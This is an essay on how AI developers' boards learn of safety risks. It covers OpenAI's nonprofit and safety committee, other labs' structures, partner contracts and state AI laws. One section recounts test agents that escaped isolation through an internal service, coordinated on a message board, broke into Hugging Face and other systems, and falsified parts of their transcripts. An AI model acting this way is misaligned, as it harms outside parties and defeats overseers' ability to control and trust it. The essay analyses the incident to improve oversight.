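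Neither CBS News nor Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, identifies who at OpenAI decided to scrap the release. CBS News attributes the decision to the company. Jackson calls it "seemingly unilateral", meaning that OpenAI acted without an outside authority. Managers may have abandoned the release before the safety committee had to consider it, or the committee may have refused approval. A manager explained the decision publicly, but that would be normal in either case.

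The directors would need a report even if managers had made the decision alone. An unreleased model that goes beyond its instructions can still do damage inside the company, and staff may use the same training methods for the next model. A reporting rule limited to models proposed for release would miss both problems.

### Who sits on both boards

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the PBC's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the agreements, argues that this overlap gives the Foundation a built-in conflict of interest. The Foundation can appoint and remove the PBC's directors, but most of the directors who would use that power would be judging themselves.

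OpenAI's *Our structure* defends the overlap as a way "to avoid fragmented governance" and to keep the mission and commercial success moving together. The overlap also helps with reporting. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, who were all on the safety committee in 2024, are directors of both organisations, so they have a legal right to inspect the PBC's records and hear its commercial plans first-hand. A committee of outsiders only would be more independent, but it would rely more on what the PBC chose to send it. Having some members on both boards is therefore reasonable, though it's harder to see why nine of the eleven Foundation directors need to be.

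Critics also point to business ties. In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that David Vélez, founder of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, chief executive of the financial company BNY, would join both boards. *Not For Private Gain* notes that their companies are significant enough customers that OpenAI profiles them on its website. *OpenAI Report Card* also lists D'Angelo among those with personal equity in Cerebras, a chip company that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreement with California. Such ties don't prove that a director would ignore a safety warning, but they make it more awkward to delay a product that a business partner depends on. The California agreement lets the PBC's own board decide whether a relationship compromises a director's judgment.

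The agreements gave OpenAI a year, until late October 2026, to have a second director who served only on the nonprofit's board. In September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the safety committee. Like Kolter, he is an observer on the PBC's board.

Even *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that Christiano's appointment met the requirement, though it calls it the bare minimum. The wording of the California agreement leaves some room for argument. It called for at least one "current" nonprofit director, in addition to Kolter, to serve only on the nonprofit's board, and OpenAI itself said that a second director would "transition" to that role. Christiano was not a director in October 2025. OpenAI added him without taking anyone off the PBC's board, so the share of nonprofit directors who also sit on the PBC's board fell only from seven of eight to nine of eleven. Delaware's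 version calls for two directors who don't serve on the PBC's board, and OpenAI now has them.

Christiano's appointment probably matters mainly because of what he knows and believes. He estimated the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4 percent in the next year and 15 percent in the next three years, though he warned that these figures were subjective. He also wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A director who holds that view is unlikely to be satisfied with a short, reassuring summary. He added that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular.

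His access is less certain than Kolter's, because the agreements guarantee only the committee's chair the papers that an observer receives. He also remains an adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests frontier models, where he will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This protects the government from a conflict of interest, but it also prevents him from informally passing the center's test results to the committee.

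### Staff, dissent and the annual report

The committee's members are all part-time directors, so they need staff to read the evidence for them. An analyst working for the committee could compare the tests of successive checkpoints and suggest which ones the directors should ask about. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC, although it had hired people for its grants and general operations. The committee could be borrowing the PBC's staff without announcing it, but those staff would still depend on the PBC for their careers.

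Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked at the Musk trial whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research. He indicated that it did not, and described the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain objects that this description ignores the nonprofit's duty to oversee the PBC. But the question was about researchers, and a committee can supervise safety work without doing research. His answer still suggests that he sees safety mainly as the PBC's job, which would help explain why the nonprofit has not visibly used its right to demand staff.

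Employees are another possible source of information. In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed the week before, addressed a public letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They argued that OpenAI's handling of their dismissal was making former colleagues afraid to speak. Two of the three had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Wang had co-led the work on safety cases. The letter gives one side of a dispute over their dismissal, and they acknowledge that other versions are circulating. If they are right that colleagues are afraid, the contact with safety teams that OpenAI promised its directors in 2024 would be much less useful, because staff who fear for their jobs may repeat what managers have already said.

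OpenAI has said little in reply to questions about the Foundation's independence. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that the company did not respond when the news organisation CalMatters asked in October 2025 what further safeguards would protect that independence. The Foundation came closer to an answer when it announced Christiano's appointment, saying that governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".

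The PBC must also report publicly on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. It had not published the first report by September 2026, when Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to cover how the committee had used its authority, what resources it had and how it had learned of safety incidents. The agreement doesn't require the report to cover these topics, so OpenAI could comply without mentioning the committee. Not For Private Gain also wants confirmation that the committee's contractual rights would survive a stock market listing, which OpenAI is reportedly planning for 2027 or sooner. The committee belongs to another organisation but can stop the company's products, and some new shareholders may press to weaken that power.

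### Alphabet, SpaceX and Anthropic

Google DeepMind develops and tests Google's main models, but the directors of its parent, Alphabet, are legally responsible for the group. Under Delaware law, directors of a wholly owned subsidiary are generally expected to run it for the parent's benefit, so a separate board for the subsidiary would add little independent scrutiny. An evaluator's finding would normally go up through Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, to Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive and one of its directors. At each step, a manager decides whether the finding is important enough to pass on.

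Alphabet's Audit and Compliance Committee has to consider risks across search, advertising, cloud computing and much else, so the directors have to divide their time between a troubling model evaluation and many other matters. Alphabet's securities filings describe how the board oversees risk in general. An investor can learn from this description which committee is responsible for a subject, but not whether its members saw the test results for a particular model.

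xAI, which makes the Grok models, became part of SpaceX in February 2026. SpaceX's directors now oversee rockets, satellites and frontier AI, while the technical facts about Grok sit with the AI staff. Musk is the main connection between them, as chief executive of SpaceX and the founder of xAI. He probably knows more about his company's models than the head of most large groups would. The outside directors are correspondingly more dependent on one person, unless they also hear from evaluators or a safety officer directly. SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024, so the Delaware rulings on oversight may influence a court there but don't bind it.

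Anthropic has no parent company. Its own board is legally responsible for the business and its staff know the technical facts, so a report passes through one fewer organisation than at OpenAI. Anthropic also has an unusual body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect a number of directors that rises in stages to a majority of the board. A large enough majority of stockholders can change these arrangements without the trustees' consent.

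Like the OpenAI Foundation, the Trust chooses directors, but it is not a board and doesn't run the company. Its main way to respond to poor oversight is to elect different directors, which is too slow to stop a launch planned for the following week. It also needs a different kind of report, one that covers what the directors asked for, what managers gave them and how the directors responded. The trustees don't have to judge every evaluation themselves, but they can't judge the directors without this information. They would learn very little from the company's summary of a new model alone about whether the board had examined it.

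### Binding a commercial partner

None of these arrangements gives directors authority over an independent company that uses the developer's models. The SSC oversees the nonprofit and its "controlled affiliates". Microsoft held roughly 27 percent of the PBC when the restructuring closed, but OpenAI does not control Microsoft. If Microsoft repeated its 2022 test in India, the committee could use its powers over the PBC, for example to withhold the next model, but it would have a right to hear about the test only if a contract provided one.

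Such a contract must first define which tests it covers. A clause about "releases" might miss a trial in which a few thousand customers use a new model without knowing it. A better clause would apply whenever the partner exposes an unreleased or modified model to anyone outside its testing staff. Large technology companies run product experiments constantly, so the contract could exclude changes that affect neither the model nor its safeguards, such as a new layout for the same chatbot.

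The partner would then have to give notice before the test begins and report the results afterwards. For example, the contract might require ten days' notice, a written result within 30 days and a report of any serious incident within 24 hours. The notice should identify the model version, the number and location of users, the safeguards in place and any developer advice the partner has rejected. If the review panel has to approve the test, the notice should include the panel's written approval, so that nobody has to rely on an executive's account of it.

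If the partner sends the notice only to the developer's commercial staff, they may know about a breach while the directors do not, as seems to have happened in India. The contract can instead require the partner to copy each notice to the chair of the board safety committee, so that a manager cannot hide an unapproved test from the directors. The directors would not need to study every routine test.

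The developer needs a way to check that a partner's reports are complete. When the partner uses the model through the developer's servers, the developer can compare the reports with its own records of use. A partner that runs a copy of the model on its own computers holds those records itself, so the contract has to give the developer access to them or let an independent auditor inspect them. A partner that also competes with the developer will worry about revealing its product plans, so the contract can limit who sees the reports and restrict their use to safety.

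Breaking the clause must also have consequences. Damages would be a weak deterrent, because a secret test may cost the developer no money even if it puts users at risk. The right to suspend access to the model or withhold its successor would be a stronger deterrent, although a developer may hesitate to use it against a large investor or customer. For OpenAI, the contract could therefore make the Foundation a party with its own right to enforce the clause. OpenAI could also file the clause and any later amendment with California's attorney general, as it must for the contract that gives the committee its approval right.

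## What incident reports from 2026 show about who was told

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. (An agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser.) OpenAI staff had seen some of the agents' forbidden behaviour about six weeks earlier. The published accounts give precise dates for what the agents did and what staff noticed, but contain little about what executives and directors were told.

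Most of the dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August 2026. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety, released *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a joint investigation of how the agents had cooperated and why. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Their scope excluded the events in May and OpenAI's own investigation process, and they did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, so they did not check its account of which employees noticed what.

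### From the first sighting to the restarted tests

OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but they used flaws in an internal software service to exchange messages and reach the internet. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note in the service asking other agents for a missing file. Others found such notes and added their own, turning the service into a message board. By 26 May, agents had used the service to get online. Around then, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access. OpenAI has not said which team this was or whom the team told.

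On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of how well models can attack software, and linked it to the message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the test "was not required". OpenAI doesn't say whether those staff consulted anyone more senior.

The agents' activity crashed the service late on 4 July. The next day, responders opened a security incident and found signs of an administrator-level break-in. They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. On 6 July, OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the software, about the flaw the agents had exploited. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

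According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know on 5 July that the message board existed, or understand why communication between agents mattered. One team had seen the board in use in late May, and on 27 June responders had linked it to the test. The leaders had repaired a known flaw and could reasonably have thought the problem was over.

This account is convenient for those leaders because, under the *McDonald's* ruling, an officer who never hears of a red flag can hardly have ignored it in bad faith, although officers must also try to have a system that brings such facts to them. The account may still be accurate, and OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account from the same day, that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks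 before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported more bluntly that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

How OpenAI classified these events probably contributed. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company wrote that it had first understood the Hugging Face attack mainly as a security issue. Its response to the July crash fits that view. OpenAI closed the hole and restored the service within two days, as a security team would. A researcher who studies model behaviour would also have asked why agents with separate tasks were helping one another, which the repair did not address. By the end of 8 July, the agents were back on the internet and had built a new message board.

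### The attack and its discovery

The agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues estimate that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack without knowing who was behind it. When it disclosed the attack on 16 July, it had already reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

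On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity on its research systems, and staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day that OpenAI's models were probably involved, and made this public on 21 July.

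OpenAI told the victim and the public quickly once it had made the connection. The delay came earlier, in the seven days after the attack ended and in the weeks when staff had seen parts of the problem. A deadline for reporting known incidents to the board would have made little difference, because nobody in charge knew that an incident of this kind had happened.

Some of what OpenAI's managers knew in the first days was also incomplete, so a director briefed in the first week would have needed at least one correction. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using the model family behind the attack was shut down. On 29 July, OpenAI shut down another checkpoint from that family, which staff had found after that report. The number of outsiders known to be involved also grew on 28 July, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four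 other services during the same incident.

Some agents also tried to falsify the record of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw altered the logs that its graders and monitors use. Both statements can be true if they refer to different records. A director who receives a reconstruction of an incident should ask which records it is based on and whether the models could have written to them.

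### What OpenAI has said about its committee

Several of OpenAI's statements about the Hugging Face attack mention its Safety and Security Committee (SSC). On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced strict new controls on its research systems, which would slow research down, and wrote that it was "regularly briefing" the SSC on the controls and their effects. OpenAI had linked its models to the attack only the day before, so it can't have briefed the committee on the attack many times by then. But the statement is good evidence that at least some directors already knew about the attack.

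OpenAI later added that it was reviewing the incident "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee" (SSC). On 28 July, it promised to go through the completed review with the SSC and the Safety Advisory Group. In the August technical report, it wrote that the investigation and repairs had been subject to review through its established safety governance processes, and described the SSC as providing independent board-level oversight.

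The briefings show that directors received information, but the word "oversight" again does not make clear whether they had any say in the investigation or in restarting tests. OpenAI has not said publicly when the committee met, which documents it read or whether it changed anything.

None of these statements shows whether directors had heard before the attack about the May sighting, the 27 June decision or the break-in found on 5 July. Not For Private Gain also says it does not know whether the SSC was told about the earlier failures. The committee may have received a routine note about the July crash, but any such note probably left out the message board, since the leaders handling the crash did not know about it.

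An investigation commissioned by the directors themselves could have covered this. OpenAI set the period for METR and Redwood to examine and could remove non-public information from their published report, though the two groups could state whether they thought anything important was missing. They also gave OpenAI a private report with more than 100 passages of the agents' unedited reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30. The SSC would have had good reason to ask for the private report, but the public version doesn't indicate whether it did.

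OpenAI hired outside counsel, and the security company CrowdStrike worked for those lawyers. Companies often arrange investigations this way to keep the findings confidential in later lawsuits. Under the Delaware rule described earlier, a company normally can't use this confidentiality to withhold findings from its own directors. But the SSC's chair is only an observer at the commercial company that hired the lawyers, so his access depends on the agreement with California.

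OpenAI's plans for future incidents are more specific about staff than about directors. The company is writing rules on which model behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who decides to pause a test, notify an affected outsider or approve a restart. These are the right questions, and an answer to the last one might have changed what happened on 7 July. But the published plan gives the SSC no part in these decisions and includes no rule for telling it about them.

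### The Australian Medicare portal

OpenAI took longer to notify the affected party in another case. In June 2026, its agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September.

The first delay, between June and August, was a failure of detection, and the main remedy is better monitoring. The second was a delay in reporting. At least ten days, and possibly more than five weeks, passed between discovery and notice, whereas OpenAI had told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection.

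There could be innocent reasons for this, such as staff needing time to confirm what the agents had done and to find the right office in a foreign government. But OpenAI was already reviewing the Hugging Face attack under the SSC's oversight, so directors had an obvious occasion to ask which outside systems OpenAI's agents had entered and when the company had told each owner. A government would also want early notice, even if the facts were incomplete, because its own records may show what the agents did.

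### Tests by outside contractors

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had broken into three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. The tests went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Reuters reported on 5 August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing.

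Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's incident the most serious of the three. It attributes the incidents at Anthropic and Meta to an outside vendor's faulty set-ups, which did not properly isolate the models' environments. Irregular, a contractor that evaluates the security risks of AI models, carried out the tests in the Meta case and in another involving Google.

A contractor adds a step to the reporting line. Its engineers know how they configured the test, while the developer knows the model and may hold the records of what it did. Either could notice a problem and assume the other had intended it. If the contractor's engineers find a mistake, they may tell only their contact at the developer, who must then decide whether to pass it on. They also have an incentive to stay quiet, because they would be reporting their own employer's error to a customer.

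A contractor that tests models for both Meta and Google could discover that the same faulty set-up affects both, which neither developer could see alone. Confidentiality clauses might stop it from warning the second developer. Contracts could avoid this by letting the contractor tell all its customers about a fault in its own test environment without identifying the model that exposed it.

Outside testing is usually a safeguard, but in these cases it also harmed third parties. A board that receives a contractor's findings about a model should therefore also receive any report of what went wrong during the test, preferably from someone other than the manager who hired the contractor.

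### Who knew, and when

The table treats the OpenAI case as four events because different people learned of them at different times. "Not stated" means the accounts discussed in this section give no date. Companies rarely publish their internal briefings, so directors or executives may have been told even where no date is given.

| Event | Staff knew | Executives knew | Directors knew | Affected party told | Public told |
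|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: message board and internet access, May | Late May | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Early August |
| OpenAI: test linked to suspicious activity and allowed to continue, 27 June | 27 June | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | By 26 August |
| OpenAI: crash on 4 July and break-in found the next day | 5 July | Response leaders knew part of it by 5–6 July; others not stated | Not stated | JFrog, 6 July (software flaw only) | By 26 August |
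| OpenAI: attack on Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 20 July | During the response; exact date not stated | By 21 July | Hugging Face found it independently; OpenAI told it on 20 July | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal, June | August | Not stated | Not stated | 10 September | Not stated |
| Anthropic: three breaches, in tests going back to April | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 30 July |
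| Meta: breach in a test by Irregular | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 5 August, through the press |
| Google: case in a test by Irregular | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The directors' column contains only one date, which comes from OpenAI's public statement. For the other seven events, an outsider can't tell whether the board received a full report within a day or learned of the matter in the news. It is almost as hard to tell when executives were told. OpenAI wrote that its teams reported regularly to executive leadership during the response to the Hugging Face attack, but gave no date for the first report.

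The table also shows that OpenAI told JFrog about the software flaw on 6 July, within a day of finding the break-in. This followed a well-established custom among software companies of telling a supplier about a flaw in its product before attackers can use it. OpenAI has not described a similar custom for telling the SSC what its agents had done with the flaw.

### Rules that would have caught each case

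The best opportunity to inform OpenAI's directors was between 5 and 7 July. Staff had a formal security incident, a crashed service and evidence of an administrator-level break-in by agents under test, and they were about to restart the same kind of test. A rule could require management to tell the chair of the board safety committee before restarting any test in which a model has broken out of its limits. The chair would not need to understand the software to ask whether staff had seen similar behaviour before. Someone would have had to look for the answer, and might have found the alert of 27 June, which was only eight days old on 5 July.

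This might not have prevented the attack. The chair might have accepted an assurance that the flaw was fixed, as the response leaders apparently did. But he would have had four days before the first intrusion into Hugging Face to ask for more.

A rule for staff would have been enough for 27 June itself. It could let on-call responders stop a test on their own authority but require the agreement of someone senior in safety to continue one that has set off a security alert. Continuing would then take more effort than stopping, and there would be a record of who agreed. The directors could receive a monthly count of these decisions, with a sentence on each.

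Cases like the sighting in late May need a simpler rule. Anyone who sees a model reach the internet without permission, or communicate with agents it should be isolated from, would report it within a day to one person who collects all such cases. That person could have connected the May sighting with the June alert. Whether to report should depend on what the model did, whichever team notices it, because OpenAI found that such behaviour doesn't always fit its usual categories of safety and security incidents.

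OpenAI's own remedy relies more on software. It has expanded the automated monitoring of its models' written reasoning, which triggers the 30-minute alerts described earlier. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI refined its monitoring methods with knowledge of this incident. Even if it is right, people had already traced suspicious activity to the test by 27 June, well before the alert would have come. Monitoring would have helped in the Medicare case, where staff apparently noticed nothing for weeks.

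Preventing a delay like the second one in the Medicare case requires a deadline that starts when staff discover unauthorised access to someone else's system. They might have three days to notify the owner, with a copy to the committee chair. If they wanted longer, they would have to give the chair a reason.

The rule belongs in the contracts Anthropic, Meta and Google have with their testing contractors. If a model made contact with a system outside the test, the contractor would have 24 hours to tell both the person it usually deals with at the developer and a named safety officer there, who would have to inform the board safety committee. These companies may already have such clauses. Anthropic's breaches came from tests going back to April and became public at the end of July. Without the missing dates, nobody outside can tell whether the contractor, the developer or neither was slow.

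### The case against reporting every anomaly

Most of these early signs looked minor at the time. The first message on the board was a request for a missing file. The alert of 27 June concerned suspicious network activity during a test in which models were supposed to attack software, so a responder could easily have taken it for normal behaviour. OpenAI also says that models often find unintended ways to complete a task, and that it has fixed most of the ones it has seen. All current frontier models find such workarounds to some extent.

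There is also too much material for part-time directors to review. OpenAI's ExploitGym experiments in July launched tens of thousands of agents, and those on the main message board exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, each so long that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. If managers sent directors every anomaly, the directors would soon stop reading and would miss the important report, but managers could still say afterwards that the board had been told.

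The objection is right about anomalies, but the rules above mostly concern decisions, which are far fewer. The public record shows two decisions before the attack on Hugging Face that a director might have wanted to know about: letting the test continue on 27 June and restarting testing on 7 July. Reporting them would not have required anyone to predict the attack, because a model had already broken a limit that OpenAI had set and staff had decided to go on.

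That count involves some hindsight. The public knows about these two decisions because a disaster followed them, and OpenAI may have made dozens of similar ones that led to no disaster. Not For Private Gain notes that one employee told Time magazine related incidents had "been happening for a while". Blumenthal (2026), a US senator, raised the employee's statement in a letter to OpenAI on 9 September and asked for answers by 24 September. If such incidents happened every week, even a narrow rule would produce frequent reports, but directors would probably also want to know that the incidents were so common.

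OpenAI could test a draft reporting rule before adopting it. It has already searched millions of past training and test runs for misbehaviour, so staff could apply the rule to the first half of 2026 and count how often it would have required a call to the committee chair. The argument that the rule would overwhelm directors would be weak if it had required only four calls, but four hundred would mean that it needs a higher threshold, and directors would have learned something important about the company's tests.

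## Statutes, codes and agreements that require reports to directors

Governments have begun to regulate how developers report severe risks, in addition to any escalation rules that developers adopt voluntarily. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws, the European Union has a code of practice, and six American companies signed an accord with the White House in September 2026. Most of the reports go to a public authority or onto the developer's website. Only California and Illinois set a deadline for developers to report to their directors, and it applies to complaints that staff make through an anonymous channel. None of the three state laws requires anyone to show directors test results.

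A duty to inform the state or to publish can still help directors, because it forces the company to write a document that directors have a right to ask for. But managers can fully comply without ever showing the board that document.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Most of its duties fall on large developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.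 The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user.

A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. These include the "internal governance practices" that ensure staff carry out the framework, and how the company reviews risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or use it extensively internally. The framework must also cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the systems meant to oversee it.

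The law lets the developer choose its governance practices. A framework could describe a board committee that reads every risk assessment or a staff panel that answers to the chief executive, and either would count as a description of internal governance. The required review could also end with a manager.

However, a large developer has to follow its own framework. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, so a promise to directors becomes enforceable once the developer includes it in the framework. For example, OpenAI promises in its *Frontier Governance Framework* to present material changes to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). If managers skipped that presentation, California could seek a penalty. Company lawyers therefore have a reason to keep promises to the board few and vague.

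SB 53 requires a review when a company decides to use a model extensively in-house, which improves on rules that begin at public release, but it doesn't define "extensively". Its definition of deployment covers making a model available to any third party for use, so a limited release counts. The definition excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model. That exception clearly covers outside evaluators such as METR. A company might argue that it also covers a blind trial on customers, like Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India, because the purpose was to find out how the model performed.

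SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. The office must restrict these summaries to staff who need them, and the public can't obtain them under the state's records law. SB 53 gives directors no right to the summaries, so a state official could know more than an outside director about how the company uses an unreleased model. A board could fix this by asking for a copy of each summary on the day it goes to the state.

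Developers must also report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. It covers death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by theft of or tampering with its weights, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to undermine monitoring or controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

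The attack on Hugging Face may not have met this definition. Nobody died, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. However, some agents falsified passages in their transcripts during a test meant to provoke hacking rather than deception, so the deception clause arguably applied. Still, a board that used the statutory definition as its own escalation rule would hear about very few incidents.

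The public receives the framework, any material change to it within 30 days, and a transparency report by the time each new or substantially modified model is deployed. A large developer's report must summarise its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. The company may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it must keep the removed material for five years, and directors can ask for the full version.

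SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. A company could be penalized under this rule for publicly claiming that its board had reviewed a model when the board had not.

### The anonymous staff channel

SB 53 requires developers to give information to directors only in its section on whistleblowers. A large developer must give certain employees a way to report anonymously if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's rules on frontier models. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers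 and directors.

Directors see both what an employee alleged and what management did about it. This is better evidence than a manager's summary of staff morale, and a bare count of complaints would probably not satisfy a duty to share "the disclosures and responses". Because SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its own framework, employees can also use the reporting channel for breaches that have caused no harm, such as when an evaluator thinks managers skipped a promised review of a model that seems safe.

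If an employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the developer doesn't have to share the disclosure with that person but must still share it with the other directors. The wording doesn't expressly forbid telling the accused person, and it doesn't exclude that person's close colleagues. It also doesn't specify who runs the reporting channel. If a lawyer who reports to the chief executive runs it, a complaint about the chief executive passes through someone the chief executive can dismiss. A developer could avoid this by hiring an outside firm to run the channel and send each disclosure straight to the chair of the board safety committee.

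The channel covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That clearly includes evaluators, but it may not include a researcher who notices something odd while training a model, and it excludes contractors like Irregular's engineers because they are not the developer's employees. The channel also might not have helped the OpenAI staff who knew in 2022 that Microsoft had gone ahead in India against their advice. They would have needed to believe that the test posed a catastrophic danger or that OpenAI itself had broken the rules, and a test of an early GPT-4 answering search queries probably met neither condition.

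Sharing disclosures once a quarter is also slow. If an employee had reported the agents' message board on 26 May 2026, and OpenAI shared disclosures with directors at the end of each June and September, the directors would have heard before the attack on Hugging Face in July. If OpenAI had instead last shared disclosures on 25 May, it could have waited until late August to tell them. The channel works better for a continuing problem, such as a team that regularly skips reviews, than for one that could become an emergency within weeks.

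The disclosures go to the directors of the developer, which SB 53 defines as whoever trains the model, so directors elsewhere in a corporate group may not receive them. At OpenAI, the developer is presumably the commercial company, OpenAI Group PBC, whose board does not include the SSC's chair, Zico Kolter. He should receive the disclosures anyway under OpenAI's agreement with California, but Paul Christiano has no such guarantee. At Google, the disclosures could properly go to a subsidiary's directors and never reach Alphabet's board.

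A company might also be able to ignore the quarterly rule without anyone noticing. The $1 million penalty covers breaches of the part of SB 53 in California's business code, whereas the staff channel is in the labour code. An employee can sue over a breach of the labour provisions and recover her legal fees if she wins, but an employee who complained anonymously is unlikely to know whether the directors ever read her complaint.

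Evaluators may prefer to write directly to a director. SB 53 forbids retaliation against covered employees who take qualifying concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee with power to investigate. The list does not name outside directors, so an evaluator who lost her job after emailing one would have to argue that a director counts as a person with authority over her. That reading seems right, but she would bear the burden of proving it. California's general whistleblower law may also protect her.

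### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The Act requires the same kind of framework, transparency report and three-monthly summary of internal-use risk as California's law, and uses the same thresholds for computing power and harm (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a law firm's guide (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), lists New York's thresholds as harm to 100 people and $100 million in computing costs, but neither figure is in the amended text.

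New York is stricter in several ways. A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject. Developers must submit the internal-use summaries every three months unless the state office that receives them agrees to another schedule. They must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

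For directors, New York's act is weaker than California's because it has no reporting channel for staff and does not require any report to the board. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the three state laws' approach as the basis for a de facto national standard. If a national rule followed New York's version, directors would lose the one report that state law now guarantees them.

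Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but developers have until 2028 to publish a framework and hire an auditor. They must report incidents within 72 hours, as in New York. SB 315 repeats California's provisions on a channel for staff complaints almost word for word, including the quarterly report to officers and directors and the exception for any of them accused in a complaint.

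SB 315's main innovation is an annual independent audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The auditor sees all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, though the developer can require the auditor to read these on site without taking notes. A July 2025 version of California's SB 53, analysed by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would also have required annual independent audits, starting in 2030, but the enacted law does not.

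The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied and explain any material deviation. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. A director would find the assessment of those staff especially useful, because the board depends on them for its own information.

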